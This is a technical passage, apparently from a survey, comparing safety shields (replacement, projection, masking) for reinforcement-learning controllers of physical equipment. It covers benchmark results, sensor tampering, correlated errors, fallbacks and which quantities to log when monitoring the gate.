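Before giving a safety model any control over the cooling, an operator could run it in shadow mode alongside such a controller, recording each correction it would have made. The operator would learn how often the model would have changed a setpoint, and could compare the model's predictions with the temperatures that followed.

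## Shielding methods compared on the same tasks

The systems in the previous sections control different equipment with different safety models, so their results do not show whether replacement, projection or masking works best. A fair comparison needs to test each method on the same task with the same allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues included two of these methods in the shield they designed in 2017, which they illustrated with the water tank from the first section.

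### Computing a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues start from two descriptions. One is a specification of what must never happen, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For the tank, part of it reads

$$
G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)
$$

*G* means "at every step" and each *X* means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. Other parts apply the same rule to opening and require the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres. The other description is an abstraction, a coarse model of the tank that contains only the bounds on the flows.

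Software combines the two into a game between the valve controller and the environment, which may choose any flows within the bounds. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The software looks for the winning region, the states from which the controller can respect the specification forever, whatever the environment does. This is an invariant safe set, and the software can find it by working backwards from failure:

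1. If the tank holds 1 litre and the valve has to stay closed for one more second, the tank may run dry, so this state is not in the winning region.
2. With 2 litres and two seconds to go, the next state may be the one in step 1, so this state drops out too.
3. With 3 litres and three seconds to go, the next state may be the one in step 2, so it also drops out.

Closing the valve is therefore forbidden at 3 litres but allowed at 4 litres, where at least 1 litre will remain when the valve can open again. The software does this calculation before learning starts. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computational effort grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so the method suits only small problems.

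If the abstraction is wrong and the tank does something the model excludes, such as gaining 5 litres in a second, the controller counts as having won the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. Fulton and Platzer's method for cruise control similarly lifts its restrictions on the learner after a mismatch. A designer who wants protection after a mismatch has to add a fallback.

### Two positions and minimum interference

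In masking, the shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In replacement, the shield comes after the learner and overrides the chosen action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a controller that no longer learns and has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner rank several actions instead of submitting one, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe action. In the greenhouse, where the allowed interval is 18 to 22 °C, a controller might rank 26 °C first and 21.5 °C second. The heater would then receive 21.5 °C instead of the fallback of 20 °C.

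They also prove that the shield has minimum interference, meaning it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. If the abstraction is imprecise, the shield can still block harmless actions. For example, if the tank's outflow never exceeds half a litre a second in practice, closing the valve at 3 litres is harmless, but the shield still forbids it. The gate in the formaldehyde system has no such guarantee, even relative to its own model.

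### A benchmark with one safety model

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three treatments on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a drone, which moves in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and one version of PPO handle continuous actions, while deep Q-network (DQN) and a second version of PPO choose from a fixed list of actions.

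All three treatments used the same invariant safe set. To check an action, the software calculates every state that the drone could reach in the next step and tests whether all of them lie in the set:

$$
Cc+|CG|\,\mathbf{1}\le q
$$

Here *c* is the centre of the predicted states, and *G* describes how far disturbances can move the drone from it. Each row of *C* and *q* expresses one limit, and **1** is a column of ones used to add up the possible deviations. For example, if the height limit were 1.5 metres, an action with a predicted height of 1.4 metres and a possible deviation of 0.05 metres would pass, because the worst case is 1.45 metres. If the possible deviation were 0.15 metres, the action would fail, because the worst case would be 1.55 metres.

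In the main comparison, replacement meant choosing at random from the safe actions. The table shows the drone results for three of the algorithms over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better. (The printed reward formula gives values between 0 and 1, so the researchers seem to have subtracted 1.) For the unchecked controller, the percentages are violations, presumably as a share of steps. For replacement and projection, they are the share of steps in which the safety check changed the action.

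| Algorithm | No check | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (94%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 (0%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 (95%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

None of the shielding methods allowed a violation, as expected from the proof. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average, but the ranking depends on the algorithm. Projection had the highest reward with continuous PPO, and masking had the highest with TD3. When PPO chose from a list of actions, the unshielded controller never broke a limit in the test and got slightly more reward than any of the shielded ones in the table. The paper also reports an "intervention rate" for masking, but this is based on the sizes of safe sets, not the number of changed actions, so it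 isn't comparable with the rates for the other methods.

Replacing an action with a random safe one mostly worked better than replacing it with a failsafe controller's action, the kind of fallback closest to the gate's. Random replacement gave higher rewards with four of the five algorithms, for example −0.15 compared with −0.21 for SAC. One possible reason is that it exposes the learner to many safe actions, while a failsafe controller always responds to a given state in the same way. Ceusters and colleagues found the opposite on their energy site, where a designed fallback beat repeated random proposals. A random action may also be a poor choice for equipment that people depend on, even if every possible draw is safe.

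Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the solver without a solution, so the system still needed a fallback. Moving an action to the edge of the safe set also tended to leave few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row made the set very small. Krasowski and colleagues suggest moving the action slightly inside the set instead. Based on their evidence, they would not recommend projection unless a designer already has a suitable safety model for it.

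Both tasks are small simulations with exact measurements and a known model. The drone has six state variables, and the researchers write that the form of safe set used here would take too much computation for larger systems.

### What the learner records

The benchmark also tested how the learner should record a step in which the shield changed its action, the credit problem from the energy-management section. These are the results for continuous PPO with a random safe replacement:

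| What the learner stores | Reward | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Its own proposal | −0.39 | 23% |
| Its own proposal, with a penalty | −0.28 | 10% |
| The action that ran | −0.43 | 86% |
| The action that ran, and its own proposal with a penalty | −0.36 | 41% |

When PPO stored only the action that ran, the controller ended up proposing unverified actions in 86% of steps. Replacement actions are unsuitable training data for PPO, and these records don't indicate that the original proposal was unsafe. With TD3 and the same kind of record, the rate was 7%. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the learner's own proposal with a penalty where possible, but warn that a badly chosen penalty could lead the learner to neglect the task.

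### Masking a continuous setpoint

With a list of actions, masking simply removes the unsafe ones. A flow of nitrogen has no such list, so the network's output has to be rescaled. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe three ways of doing this. In the simplest, the network outputs a number *z* between −1 and 1, and the software converts it to a position within the allowed interval. For the formaldehyde plant's interval from 4 to 7, the midpoint is 5.5 and half the width is 1.5:

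$$
u=5.5+1.5z
$$

The same outputs give different flows when the interval changes:

| Network output *z* | Flow if the interval is 4 to 7 | Flow if the interval is 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.07 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |

Every output is allowed as long as *z* stays between −1 and 1. Stolz and colleagues derive the learning rule for outputs drawn from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. An output of 1.2 would give a flow of 7.3, so the software must cut such values back to 1 before rescaling them.

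The ray mask takes a proposal from the full scale and moves it towards the middle of the allowed interval. If the scale runs from 0 to 7 and the allowed interval from 4 to 7, the mask squeezes proposals between 0 and 5.5 into the range from 4 to 5.5 and leaves higher proposals unchanged. A proposal of 4.5 becomes about 5.2, even though 4.5 was already allowed. The distributional mask instead cuts off the part of the network's probability distribution outside the interval and scales the rest up to 100%. If the network draws flows from a normal distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the draws fall between 4 and 7. After masking, most flows lie between 4 and 5.

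With several setpoints, separate intervals can waste most of the allowed actions. Suppose a boiler and a heat pump together have to supply 0.85 to 1.15 MW. If both machines get an interval of the same width around 0.5 MW, neither may leave the range from 0.425 to 0.575 MW, since otherwise the total could break the limit. A boiler at 0.9 MW with a heat pump at 0.1 MW would be ruled out. Stolz and colleagues avoid this with zonotopes, shapes built from a centre and a set of directions:

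$$
\begin{pmatrix}\text{boiler}\\ \text{heat pump}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}+z_1\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.4\end{pmatrix}+z_2\begin{pmatrix}0.075\\0.075\end{pmatrix}
$$

The output *z₁* shifts production from one machine to the other without changing the total, and *z₂* changes the total by at most 0.15 MW. Setting *z₁* to 1 and *z₂* to 0 gives the combination of 0.9 and 0.1 MW. The masking in the earlier benchmark could use only separate intervals, which may partly explain its weak result with some algorithms.

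### What masking costs

A masked controller needs the allowed interval at every step, during training and in operation. A gate with a fixed fallback needs only a yes or no for the proposed value, which can be much easier to compute. If the safety model is late or returns no interval, the masked controller has no setpoint to send. These masks also require the allowed set to be in one piece, so they could not handle the drone in the first section, whose safe headings form two intervals.

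Masking also removes a sign that the interval may be wrong. Suppose a wrong diagnosis produces an interval from 1 to 2 when the tank needs a flow of 5.6. An unmasked controller might propose 5.6, and the gate would reject it. The rejection would not protect the tank, but an engineer could find the disagreement in the records. A masked controller would output a value between 1 and 2, leaving no disagreement in the records. An operator could still detect the problem by running an unmasked controller in shadow mode and comparing its proposals with the interval.

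### Masking against replacement

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each method. In the Seeker task, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a drone, and in the last a two-legged robot learns to walk without exceeding a power limit. Replacement again meant a random allowed action. Higher returns are better:

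| Method | Seeker | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Rescaled output | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Masking was clearly better than replacement in the Seeker and walking tasks and about equal with the drones. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better when the allowed set is not too small a share of all actions. That share averages 70% in the Seeker task and about a quarter with the drones. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, since masking had its largest lead there even though less than a tenth of the robot's actions are allowed. With so few allowed actions, a replacement check gives an untrained controller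 a random action almost every time, which makes coordinated steps hard to learn.

The walking task also shows why PPO alone is a weak comparison. An episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power limit, so the unmasked PPO controller got little practice. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all its actions exceeded the limit imposed on the masked controllers.

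In this task, rescaling the output took 1.6 times as much computing time as PPO alone, replacement took 2.5 times as much, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as much. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

### Newer work on projection

Under projection, proposals of 7.4 and 60 both become 7, so the plant's response gives the learner no information about which was closer to being allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses this effect, called action aliasing, and examines whether designers should build the correction into the policy or treat it as part of the environment. Building it into the policy lets the training algorithm account for how the proposal affects the corrected action. But once a proposal is beyond the limit, changing it slightly still gives 7, so a training signal that passes through the correction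 vanishes. A penalty that grows with the distance to the limit would distinguish 7.4 from 60. For the ray mask, Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO's learning rule is the same whether the correction is part of the policy or the environment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines deep reinforcement learning with the repeated look-ahead of model predictive control. A neural network, the safety critic, uses the safety-relevant readings to estimate whether the system will stay within its limits over a fixed number of steps. The shield then changes the proposed action as little as the critic's estimate requires. Because the shield is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action affects the action the system carries out.

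A learned safety critic removes the need to write the limits on the state by hand, which is the hardest part of many methods in this comparison. However, engineers can read neither the critic nor the controller it checks. The critic can also be wrong about situations that were rare in its training data, so engineers have to establish the shield's protection by testing.

### Removing the shield after training

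A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to be safe on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield placed after the learner has to stay on after training. This applies even if the learner is trained with a penalty for its unsafe proposals, because the penalty does not guarantee that it will stop making them.

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues supports this indirectly. After training with projection, SAC still proposed unverified actions in 52% of steps, and adding a penalty reduced this only to 49%. With random replacement, the rate was 5%. For PPO with a list of actions, random replacement and a penalty, the rate rounds to zero.

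These rates do not show how often the drone would have crashed without the check. An unverified action may be harmless, and a low rate may apply only in the states where the shield kept the drone. The researchers left the check on whenever they tested a shielded controller.

Phan and colleagues tested their retrained insulin and rover controllers without the safety check. Both did much better than before retraining, so learning alongside a safety check does not have to make a controller dependent on it. The rover still failed a few times, which is a reason to keep the check.

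When a masked controller outputs a position within the interval, that output can be converted to a flow only after the safety model supplies the interval. If the full scale from 0 to 7 replaced the interval, an output of 0.07 would give a flow of about 3.7 instead of 5.6, a setpoint that the controller never learned to choose.

A direct test would be to run each trained controller from the same starting states with and without its shield and count the violations. A designer could repeat this test for every treatment and every way of recording rejected actions.

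| Treatment | What it needs from the safety model | Effect on learning | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A yes or no for each proposal, and one safe action | The plant's response may have little to do with the proposal; a penalty helps | Krasowski and colleagues: no violations, best average reward with the drone, 0 to 23% of steps changed without a penalty |
| Projection | The limits of the allowed set, in a form that a solver can handle | Many different proposals lead to the same action at the edge | Krasowski and colleagues: no violations, lower reward than replacement with four of five algorithms, 12 to 52% of steps changed without a penalty |
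| Masking | The whole allowed set at every step, in one piece if actions are continuous | The learner explores only allowed actions, but its output may depend on the interval for its meaning | Krasowski and colleagues: no violations, mixed rewards; Stolz and colleagues: better than replacement in two tasks, about equal in two |

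## How the gate fails, compared across the cases

The shielding tests in the previous section used exact measurements and a known model. Real equipment offers neither, and the cases differ in what they rely on instead:

| Case | Source of the limit | What the safety claim rests on | After a rejection | Who or what acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant | Best-scoring range in an influence diagram | Expert-derived equations, probabilities and costs | The operator sees the range | Operator | Human trial on a simulator |
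| Cruise control, Fulton and Platzer | Proved model of the car's motion | Computer-checked proof, if the car matches the model | The learner chooses only allowed actions, until an observation contradicts the model | Software | Proof and simulation |
| Insulin, Phan and colleagues | Patient equations and a glucose limit | Simulation with the pump off | The pump stops | Pump | Simulation |
| Insulin, Huang and colleagues | Learned glucose forecast | Accuracy of the forecast | A rescaled dose | Pump | Simulation |
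| Energy site, Ceusters and colleagues | Heat balance with a tolerance | Accuracy of the predicted heat | A priority rule or a new proposal | Software | Simulation; a related method ran in four household installations |
| Factory heating network | Fixed temperature limits | Measured temperature and the existing controller | The existing controller takes over | Software | Three-day deployment |
| Data-centre cooling, Safari | Thermal model fitted to safe records | Accuracy of the model and of the assumed load | The nearest allowed setpoint | Software | Simulation |
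| Data-centre cooling, Google | Limits set by operators | Two separate checks of those limits | A neutral state | Software, with operators able to take over | Deployment, company figures |

Fulton and Platzer make the strongest safety claim, but they tested it only in simulation. The systems that ran on real equipment relied on unproven formulas or on limits that people had set.

In most of these cases, the learned controller and the safety model also use the same readings. Fixed limits on the setpoint, like those of Google's operators, are an exception. They don't depend on the readings, so a faulty sensor can't change them, but this also means they can't adapt to the state of the plant.

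### Errors with a shared cause

If 2% of a controller's proposals are unsafe and the interval wrongly admits 5% of those, then 0.1% of all decisions are false acceptances, or about two a week with a decision every five minutes.

Now suppose half of the unsafe proposals come from a bad sensor that also shifts the interval, and 90% of these pass. The other half pass at the old rate of 5%:

$$
0.01\times 0.90+0.01\times 0.05=0.0095
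$$

False acceptances rise to 0.95% of decisions, or about 19 a week. Halving the safety model's 5% error rate would only lower this to about 0.93%, whereas halving the number of unsafe proposals that come from the sensor would lower it to 0.5%.

In the earlier data-centre example, one wrong sensor reading can cause errors in both the controller and the safety model. The aisle's limit is 25 °C, the supply air is at 18 °C, and each extra degree of supply air raises the next aisle reading by 0.5 °C. Suppose the aisle is at 26 °C but the sensor reads 24 °C. Because the reading is below the limit, the controller proposes raising the supply air to 19.5 °C to save energy. The safety model predicts an aisle temperature of 24.75 °C, so the gate accepts the setpoint, and the aisle warms to 26.75 °C. With the correct reading, the highest allowed setpoint would have been 16 °C.

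A wrong fault diagnosis can have the same effect. When the formaldehyde plant's main nitrogen supply fails, the model of Mietkiewicz and colleagues wrongly diagnoses a control valve failure for about ten seconds. The recommended flow is 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for a valve failure, but 0 to 1.5 while the backup supply starts. These ranges do not overlap, so a flow that suits one diagnosis fails under the other. Ten seconds is too short to matter much, but a wrong diagnosis that lasted ten minutes would be more serious.

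The usual remedy is to give the safety model its own sensor. If this cut the pass rate for sensor-related errors from 90% to 5%, false acceptances would return to 0.1%. The second sensor costs money to install and calibrate, and it has to be independent in practice, because two thermometers with the same calibration error will give the same wrong reading. Comparing the plant's behaviour with predictions, as Fulton and Platzer's model monitor does, can also expose a bad sensor, but only after the plant has responded.

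### Tampered readings

An attacker who alters a reading can create a shared error on purpose. Most safety filters assume perfect information about the state, as Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, point out. Their defence starts from a limit on how much an attacker could have changed a camera image or other observation. Software then calculates every state that is consistent with the observation, and the filter accepts an action only if it is safe in all of them. For a gate, this means using only the values that belong to the allowed interval of every possible state:

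$$
I(X)=\bigcap_{s\in X} I(s)
$$

Here *X* is the set of possible states. If the aisle sensor reads 24 °C and could be off by 1 °C, the aisle could be anywhere from 23 °C to 25 °C. The highest allowed supply temperature is 22 °C for an aisle at 23 °C and 18 °C for an aisle at 25 °C. The gate has to use 18 °C because the aisle may be at 25 °C. With an exact reading of 24 °C, it could have allowed 20 °C.

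Sometimes no action passes for every possible state. Rober and colleagues prove that their filter still works then if moving the control in one direction improves safety in all the states that matter. For example, cooler air helps whether the aisle is at 25 or 27 °C. A pressurised tank needs more nitrogen when its pressure is low and less when it is high, so this condition fails if both are possible.

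Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway when altered images could otherwise have steered it off, and each decision took about 0.03 seconds. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much the images are altered, so a larger alteration can defeat it. The computation needed to prepare the filter also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

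For drones, *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an attacker can change the readings of up to a given number of sensors by any amount. Checking each sensor's statistics separately can miss a careful attack, so the filter looks for groups of sensors whose recent readings fit together under the drone's equations of motion. It then guards against every state that such a group supports.

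Suppose two sensors in a tank read 101,900 and 97,500 Pa, and either could be wrong, so both pressures are possible. If the acceptable flow is 3 to 4.5 at the first pressure and 5 to 7 at the second, no flow is acceptable at both, and the system needs a fallback. If a third sensor also reads 101,900 Pa and at most one of the three is wrong, the pressure must be 101,900 Pa.

More sensors also mean more groups to examine. With eight readings, of which up to three may be false, there are 56 groups of five. Measurement noise adds a margin around each plausible state, which further narrows the choice of actions. Tan and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on a real drone.

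### Separate limits that fail together

Two setpoints can each pass their own check and still be unsafe together. Suppose a system has two flows, each with an allowed interval of 0 to 6, and their total must not exceed 10. A gate that checks the flows separately accepts 6 and 6, a total of 12. If proposals were spread evenly over both intervals, about 6% of the accepted pairs would exceed the limit. A controller that earns more reward at high flows would exceed it more often.

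The formaldehyde tank is vulnerable to this problem because nitrogen flow and pump power both affect its pressure. Independent agents choose the two values, and the gate checks each against its own range. The gate could therefore accept the lowest allowed nitrogen flow together with the highest allowed pump power, the combination that lowers the pressure fastest. The influence diagram models their combined effect, but the gate does not use it to evaluate the exact pair.

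There are several ways to prevent such a combination:

| Remedy | Effect on the two flows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter separate limits | Each flow may be 0 to 5 | Rules out about a quarter of the safe pairs, including 6 and 4 |
| Checks in sequence | After a first flow of 6, the second may be 0 to 4 | The first controller always has priority |
| A joint limit | Any pair with a total of up to 10 passes | Needs a model of the combined effect and a fallback for both flows |

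The energy site in an earlier section uses a joint limit, since its gate tests the total heat.

Successive checks can also fail in combination, because small risks add up. Suppose a gate accepts any action with at most a 0.1% risk of an accident in the next five minutes. If the controller took one action every five minutes, each with an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one accident would be 25% after a day and 87% after a week. To keep the daily risk at 1%, the gate would have to limit the risk of each action to about 0.0035%.

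*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) addresses this accumulation of risk. A controller that has to act at once has no time to simulate every possible future for a whole day. The method instead calculates in advance, for each state, the probability that the system will stay safe over the whole period. During operation, the controller can then manage long-term risk by checking only how its next action would change that probability. The method needs an accurate model of the random disturbances and accurate information about the current state, so a bad sensor would undermine it too.

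### Delay between the check and the action

A gate checks a proposed setpoint against the interval for the current state, but the state may change before the equipment acts on the setpoint. This delay can be long in the formaldehyde system because a person enters the value. Suppose the screen shows 5.6, an alarm distracts the operator for three minutes, and by then the acceptable range has moved to 3 to 5. The system updates its suggestion, but if the operator still enters 5.6, the published rule won't catch it because it checks only the agent's value.

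A second check at the moment of entry would catch this, and so would an expiry time after which the operator has to ask for a new suggestion. Both would interrupt an operator who is already busy.

In an automatic loop, the designer can extend the safety margin by the distance the system may move during the delay. The car in the braking example needs 50 metres to hold a speed of 20 m/s for half a second and then stop. If computation and the brakes add 0.2 seconds, it travels another 4 metres and needs 54. The larger margin forces the car to slow down earlier even when the delay is shorter.

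The problem remains even when the equipment is slow. The learned controller in the factory heating network acts every three minutes, an interval its designers chose to speed up the simulation and simplify the control task. According to Lademann and colleagues, the designers did not analyse whether this was often enough to capture the relevant changes.

### Oscillation at the edge

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that chatter, the back-and-forth jumps described in the first section, can be dangerous as well as inefficient. Engineers measure a model's error during ordinary motion. If the rapid changes from chatter push the error above the measured bound, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

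A common remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning to the learned value than for leaving it. The reverse switch in the insulin system works on the same principle. Suppose the upper limit for a flow is 7, the fallback is 5, and after a rejection the learned value has to fall below 6.5 before the gate accepts it again:

| Proposal | Simple gate | Gate with hysteresis |
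|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 7.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6.9 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 7.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The simple gate turns changes of 0.2 in the proposed setpoint into jumps of 1.9 in the applied setpoint. Hysteresis removes two of these jumps but rejects the second proposal of 6.9, which was within the limit.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a longer look-ahead. An ordinary predictive safety filter makes the smallest possible correction to the next command. Theirs simulates the learned controller for *M* steps and keeps the total of the present and future corrections small:

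$$
J=\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert \pi(x_j)-u_j\rVert^2
$$

Here *π(x_j)* is the learned controller's command at step *j*, *u_j* is the corrected command, and the weights *w_j* can make later corrections count less. The filter enforces the same limits but intervenes earlier to avoid a larger correction at the edge.

The researchers tested the filter on a small drone that had to stay within 0.75 metres of its starting point, while its controller tried to follow a path reaching 1.5 metres. As in the plant cases, the controller's output was a setpoint, here a position that a lower-level controller then tracked. The figures are averages over five flights:

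| Filter | Steps corrected, out of 497 | Largest correction (m) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.59 |
| One-step look-ahead | 76 | 0.46 | 30.26 |
| Ten-step look-ahead | 194 | 0.30 | 6.18 |
| One-step, with a penalty on changes | 299 | 0.44 | 15.86 |

With the ten-step look-ahead, the drone's swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, but the filter changed more than twice as many commands. In a separate simulation, a ten-step look-ahead took about 60% more computing time than a one-step look-ahead. With the penalty on changes, the filter corrected even more commands, because the penalty also slows a controller that makes fast but safe movements.

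The method has to run the learned controller in simulation. This is possible with a neural network, but the researchers note that the method does not suit a system with a person at the controls.

### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

A gate can work as designed and still be useless if the allowed interval is too narrow or too wide. If the interval is 5.5 to 5.7, every accepted flow is within 0.1 of the midpoint, so the operator could use 5.6 every time and the learned controller would add almost nothing. If the interval is 0 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 7, the gate accepts everything, so passing it gives no information about the proposal.

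The pass rate alone does not distinguish a good controller from an empty check. A useful comparison is the share of random values that would pass:

| Allowed interval, on a scale of 0 to 7 | Random values that pass | What a 95% pass rate for the controller would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 5.7 | 3% | Very close agreement, but little for the controller to add |
| 4 to 7 | 43% | Agreement well above chance |
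| 0 to 7 | 100% | Impossible, since everything on the scale passes |

A designer can also feed the gate unsafe values in a simulator and count how many it rejects. The designer can then check whether the learned value adds anything by comparing its results with those of the interval's midpoint, starting from the same state.

Safely widening a narrow interval requires a safety model that is more accurate or considers more ways of recovering. Miller and colleagues compare six designs for runtime assurance and credit only two, shielding and their own method, with finding safe switching rules that also maximise another objective, such as use of the untrusted controller. A wide interval needs additional limits, each of which can cause false rejections. The choice of discrete steps can make the interval too narrow or too wide, as in the formaldehyde diagram.

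### When the fallback is unsafe

Rejecting a setpoint protects the plant only if the fallback is safe in the state where it takes over. Each fallback in these cases can fail. Stopping an insulin pump does not help a patient whose glucose is already high, and full braking may not stop a car in time on a wet road. Setting the lowest air temperature and the highest airflow cannot cool a data hall if the cooling unit has broken down.

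The factory's fallback restores the old supervisory rules, which decide when heaters run and at what temperature. Lademann and colleagues write that local control of the pumps and valves remains active throughout. This keeps basic functions running during a switch, but both controllers therefore depend on the same pumps, valves and local software. A stuck valve could make the learned controller miss its temperature limit and then prevent the fallback from correcting the temperature.

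A baseline's good record can also mislead, because it covers only the states the baseline steered the plant into. A learned controller may empty a heat store to save money just before demand rises. The baseline might never have let the store run that low, so its years of safe operation would not show whether it could recover from there. In the factory, the operators could not tell accurately how full the store was, because its few sensors do not capture the layers of hot and cold water.

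Miller and colleagues found related failures in two kinds of look-ahead check, one that runs individual simulations and one that calculates all the states a vehicle might reach. In several simulated tasks, the states from which the backup controller could recover were too hard to calculate, so the checks tested only whether the vehicle would avoid the unsafe area. Each check allowed the vehicle to break the safety limit in some scenarios. The backup controller took over as intended but could no longer prevent the violation.

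The invariant safe sets in the first section give the strongest guarantee against this, but they take a lot of computation and block some harmless proposals. An easier option is to test the fallback from the states that the learned controller reaches, first in simulation and then, where safe, on the equipment. Tests on the equipment interrupt production, and both kinds of test cover only the states that somebody thought to include.

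Tan and colleagues acknowledge that certain sensor attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does, and that it is generally hard to check in advance whether their filter will always find an allowed command. When the filter found none in their drone tests, the drone received a command to stop moving. A drone can hover, but a chemical plant mid-reaction may need a tested shutdown sequence with its own power supply and sensors. An unnecessary shutdown can stop production for hours and introduces its own risks.

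### Monitoring the gate

The simplest measurement is the rejection rate. Phan et al., Miller et al. and Krasowski et al. report how often their safety checks intervened in simulation. The published accounts of the formaldehyde trial, the factory deployment and Google's controller do not give this figure, although these cases are closest to everyday operation.

Suppose a gate checks one proposal every five minutes and normally rejects 3% of them. It should reject about 60 proposals a week, and if the rejections were independent, most weeks would have between 45 and 75. A week with 100 rejections suggests that the controller, the safety model or the plant has changed. Real rejections tend to come in clusters, so an operator would need several weeks of records to know the normal variation.

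A falling rejection rate can also be a warning. In the earlier arithmetic, the gate rejected 1.9% of all proposals as unsafe when the errors were independent. With the shared sensor fault, it rejected only 1.05%, while false acceptances rose almost tenfold. An operator who watched only for high rejection rates would mistake the drop for an improvement.

An average can also hide a high rate in the periods that matter most. An overall rate of 3% could mean 1% in normal operation and 60% during faults, if faults take up about 3.4% of the time. The log should therefore record the plant's condition with each decision, including the diagnosis the interval depends on.

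Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues propose measuring the number of corrections, their total size, the largest correction and the rate of change of the commands. The rate of change can also be calculated without a filter. In the drone tests it rose from 2.59 to 30.26 m/s when the researchers added the one-step filter, so the oscillation came from the controller's interaction with the filter and not from the controller alone.

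Other failures call for other records:

| Quantity to log | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Difference between independent sensors that measure the same quantity | Sensor fault or tampering |
| Each change of diagnosis, with the values accepted shortly before it | Wrong interval after a misdiagnosis |
| Combined flow, heat or pressure after each set of accepted values | Separate limits that fail together |
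| Times of the reading, the check and the action | Decisions based on an outdated state |
| Size of each correction and number of switches per hour | Oscillation |
| Width of the interval and pass rate of random values | A check that is too narrow or too wide |
| Predicted and measured state after each accepted value | False acceptances and errors in the safety model |
| Time from each fallback to a safe state, and every case with no allowed value | Unsafe or missing fallback |
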